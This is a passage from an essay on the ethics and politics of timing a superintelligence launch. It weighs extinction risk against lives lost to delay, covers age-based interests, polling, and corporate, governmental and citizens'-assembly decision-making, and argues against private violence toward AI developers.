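The difference in stakes may not support him. A passenger with 40 years left who takes a 1% risk of death to save five minutes loses 146 days of life on average. An AI that cured most diseases might add years to the average life, so people who accepted a 1% risk of death to get it could live longer on average. The taxi example shows that nobody should impose a deadly risk for a trivial gain, but it doesn't settle whether they may impose one for a large gain.

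A good average is also a weaker justification than it seems when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose a launch would either kill everyone or give everyone 1,400 years, with equal probability. The average is 700 years, but nobody would live for exactly 700 years. A patient may accept such odds for herself, but a surgeon may not operate on her against her will, however good the odds. Likewise, a good average gives people a reason to agree to the launch, but it does not mean they have agreed.

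People impose small risks on one another without asking, for example by driving. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that a society may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads. The AI race meets it poorly, because a few developers create the risk, decide how large it will be, and would collect much of the profit.

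The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the probability of extinction were no higher than 2%, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". He accepts that much risk partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Häggström doesn't give a limit of his own, but he puts the current risk well above 10% and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

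Häggström cites the first nuclear test as a precedent for a few people gambling with everyone's lives. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found this very unlikely, though their report recommended further work. The test went ahead in July 1945, and the rest of the world had no say.

### Waiting is imposed too

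A 45-year-old woman with motor neurone disease will probably die within a few years. She might gladly accept a 20% risk of catastrophe for a good chance of a cure, but a ban on superintelligence takes that choice away from her. She can fairly ask why the government doesn't need her consent for a ban if a company needs her neighbours' consent to build superintelligence.

One answer is that she can accept a risk only for herself, and this treatment would endanger everyone else too. Another is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a government can end a mistaken delay. That is true for humanity as a whole, but if she dies during the delay, its effect is irreversible for her too. She is entitled to a say in the decision, and to an explanation if it goes against her.

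Medical ethics requires each patient's informed consent, but Häggström explains why that rule cannot simply carry over to AI. If everyone had a veto, nobody could start a project that affected many people, and if only some people had one, the project could go ahead without the consent of the rest. A pause faces the same problem, because one dying patient could veto it. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore forbid both building superintelligence and stopping others from building it.

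Häggström concludes that society has to consent collectively, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He said neither condition existed in 2025. An election also treats the two impositions alike, since the woman with motor neurone disease and her healthy neighbour each get one vote.

### Who gains from going sooner

In any such vote, people's interests would differ by age. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and AI would otherwise have prevented every death that year. In a rich country, a 20-year-old has about a 0.1% chance of dying within a year, so the delay makes her safer, while an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance, so it makes him less safe. For someone in their early sixties, the chance of dying during the delay equals the reduction in extinction risk.

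In his paper on timing, Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, while people who are comfortable and secure should prefer a later one. The old and the sick may not survive a delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. He includes the poor partly because they die younger. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap in average remaining years of life, but he says it doesn't close the gap.

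American polls on AI fit the prediction about age. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour a slower pace. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But younger people may simply be more afraid for their jobs, and Bostrom warns that stated preferences may not match people's interests.

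His claim about the poor depends on how quickly the benefits would reach them. A launch would expose everyone to the same risk on the same day, but the cures might take ten years longer to reach a village clinic than a private hospital. In that case, many older villagers would die before the cures arrived.

### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom adds that many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Suppose a delay takes ten million years of life from worse-off people and gives fifteen million to better-off people. The delay is worthwhile if every year counts equally, but not if a year counts double for the worse off. Giving priority to the worse off therefore usually favours an earlier launch, if the old and the sick count as worse off.

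Bostrom finds it more plausible to judge how well off people are by their whole lifespans than by how long they have lived so far. The second measure would make the old better off, because they have already had long lives. He imagines two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time. Comparing whole lifespans still tends to favour an earlier launch in rich countries, where today's children can expect longer total lifespans than today's 80-year-olds.

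Another objection is that a human life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, so more years add little. On this view, society should wait much longer, because the old would gain little from superintelligence, while the young could lose the normal lifespan they would probably have had without it.

Bostrom replies that extra years seem worth little after seventy because old age now brings illness, loneliness and dependence, which superintelligence might end. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, over two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The relatives and others who made decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued their time.

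The study is good evidence that people over 80 still value life, but it doesn't show that they have as strong a claim to more life as the young do. An 80-year-old can love life and still think that a dying 20-year-old should get the last dose of a drug.

Bostrom also judges who is worse off by how long people would live without superintelligence. But a failed launch would cut lives short too, and a five-year-old killed by AI would have had a far shorter life than nearly any patient who died during a delay. Giving priority to whoever ends up with the shortest life can therefore favour waiting, even if people never reach a point where they have lived long enough.

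### Companies and governments

A few companies currently make most of the decisions. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Altman may be right, but Austin points out that nobody elected him to make that decision.

His company would also profit from the answer it prefers. Häggström lists other motives for racing. Developers tell themselves that others would build the system anyway, that their own company is the one humanity can trust, and that they can handle the danger. He notes that distrust has created new competitors, because OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Self-interest could also lead a company to favour a pause, if the pause would preserve its lead. Either way, outsiders have reason to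 check its claims. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that the brokers' body works only because a government agency oversees it, and the AI body would have no government overseer.

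An elected government has a better claim to decide, because voters can remove it. But governments have conflicts of interest too, since they want AI for economic growth and military power. According to Austin, President Trump threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies if they tried to slow down. On September 29 he had them sign a voluntary safety accord. The next morning Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories, and days later Trump appointed him to the task force that deals with those companies. Austin concludes that the administration can choose which cooperation to allow and punish a slowdown it opposes, without a vote in Congress. In May, two thirds of Americans already thought government policy certainly or probably would not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according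 to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

Even a government with perfect motives answers only to its own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so the other 96% would have no vote in an American decision to launch superintelligence, which would put them at risk, or to prevent a launch worldwide, which would make them wait for it.

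A treaty body could represent more people, but the 2025 draft treaty would initially give the decisive votes to the United States and China. Together they have about a fifth of the world's people, and China's leaders don't face free elections. In Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), the campaign group Eumans complains that a handful of companies and two governments already set nearly all the terms of AI development. A treaty run by those two governments would reduce the companies' power but give everyone else little more say. Giving every country one vote would create a different imbalance, because Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count for as much as India, with over 1.4 billion.

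### A citizens' assembly

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and reach a decision. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, compares the AI race to Rousseau's story of a stag hunt, in which a hunter leaves to catch a hare only if he stops trusting the others to wait for the stag. The obstacle is lack of trust, as it is in Roussel and colleagues' model when both governments greatly fear losing control. Landemore argues that evaluators chosen by the companies, and applying the companies' own safety thresholds, could not reassure a rival government, but that a witness every side trusts might.

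If organisers drew an assembly of 1,000 people at random from the world's population, about 175 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. This would be much fairer than an American decision, but the small American share is a reason to doubt that the US government would obey the result. The Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. The assembly also could not inspect a data centre itself, so it would have to rely on experts, and whoever chose them could influence the outcome.

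Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a similar method to decide on genetic research. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for combining genes from different species, and the mayor feared a plague. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how the city asked a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, to decide what to do. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards much like those the scientists at Asilomar had recommended. Ordinary people can therefore reach a sensible judgment on a technical danger. But the city appointed the members rather than drawing lots, and it could enforce its rules on a laboratory within its borders, which no global assembly could do.

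*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well able to set standards of safety and responsibility but poorly suited to diagnosing why a system failed, which takes specialised knowledge and could mean sharing dangerous information. They may also be too slow in an emergency. An assembly could reasonably decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable in return for earlier cures, and leave inspectors to judge whether a particular system exceeds that level.

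Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* also quotes Landemore's suggestion to ask people through the companies' own chatbots. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, more people than any government could easily consult. But the companies would then be running a survey about whether to restrict themselves, and the survey would miss people who avoid AI because they fear it.

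### What Americans say about a pause

Until someone holds such an assembly, polls are the best evidence of what the public wants, though the good recent ones cover only the United States. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Other polls seem to show modest to strong support for a pause, depending on the question.

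| Poll | What people could choose or support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated; slow down; keep the current pace; speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
| Wall Street Journal, as Austin reports it | A pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place | 63% in favour |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast; about right; too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
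| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks; advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, 20% |

Quinnipiac found half as much support for stopping as the Wall Street Journal found for a pause, probably because Quinnipiac also offered "slow down". Many people who would accept a pause if it were the only alternative may prefer that milder option. The Wall Street Journal's question also mentioned data centres, which many people oppose for other reasons, such as their effect on electricity bills.

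Questions about extinction show the same effect. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But when an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll asked about the level of risk, only 33% called it high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

Few people wanted to go faster, however pollsters worded the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% also supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Politicians can't claim that the public wants a race or that it has approved a long ban. None of these questions mentioned patients who might die during a delay, or the risk of war over a treaty.

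Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In a Fox News poll, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

### When one mistake is enough

Who decides matters even if everyone means well. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose any one of ten people could take a drastic action that would do more harm than good. Each studies the evidence honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the action good. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one of them acts. With a hundred people, it is almost certain that someone will act.

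If the ten instead vote and act only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a mistake falls to about one in 7,000. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg therefore advise anyone in this position to defer to the group, even if that person thinks acting is right.

Real people's mistakes are seldom independent. If all ten rely on the same misleading article, they may all be wrong, and a vote protects them less. Deferring to the group can also stop a good action. Requiring everyone's consent is as bad a rule as letting anyone act alone, because if the action would help, the same arithmetic gives a 65% chance that at least one of the ten wrongly vetoes it.

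The curse applies to developers. If ten companies could each launch a superintelligence, the one that most underestimated the danger would probably launch first. The curse applies equally to people who want to stop the developers. The draft treaty lets a member country use force without the Executive Council's approval, so the member that most overestimated the danger might attack a harmless project.

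### Private violence

Private individuals are the largest group of people who might act alone. Millions of people have heard that AI could kill everyone. If even one in a million wrongly concluded that violence against AI developers was justified, several people might act on it. Nearly all advocates of a pause reject such violence, both because it would fail and because it would be wrong even if it worked.

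The title of Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay, "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction", sums up the practical argument against attacks. An attack could at most disrupt one company for a while. The other companies would continue, and the victim's colleagues would take over the work. A law or treaty can stop all the companies at once and keep them stopped.

Violence would also make such a law less likely. A pause needs public support, which is now fairly broad, and an attack would let opponents portray everyone who wants a pause as dangerous. Companies would have good reason to hide their staff and buildings, which would make inspections harder. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995 in a campaign against modern technology, without slowing it. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones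 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or end an occupation, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

These are good reasons, but they are predictions, and a desperate person may believe that his case is the exception. The moral argument doesn't depend on those predictions. A man who knows that his neighbour is a thief still may not lock the neighbour in his cellar, even if a court would also have imprisoned the thief. He has no authority to judge and punish, and the neighbour has had no chance to answer the charge. Someone who attacks a developer does far worse, because he kills or injures a person whom no court has heard and whom lawful steps could stop. He also makes a decision about everyone's future without the right to make it, which is what he accuses the developer of doing.

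Lawful force differs from private violence in ways that matter to the people it threatens. A law against building superintelligence would apply equally to every company and tell developers in advance what they may not do, so they could avoid force by obeying. Anyone accused of breaking it could challenge the evidence in court, and voters could repeal it. Someone can therefore consistently support prison sentences for building superintelligence while condemning attacks on the people building it.

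The distinction is less comforting when one country uses force against another. Under the United Nations Charter, a country may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. If treaty members bombed a data centre in a country outside the treaty without that approval, they would be enforcing a rule the country had never accepted. They might have better evidence than a private attacker, and the draft would require them to publish their reasons. But they would still make the accusation, judge it and enforce the rule against people who had no say in it.
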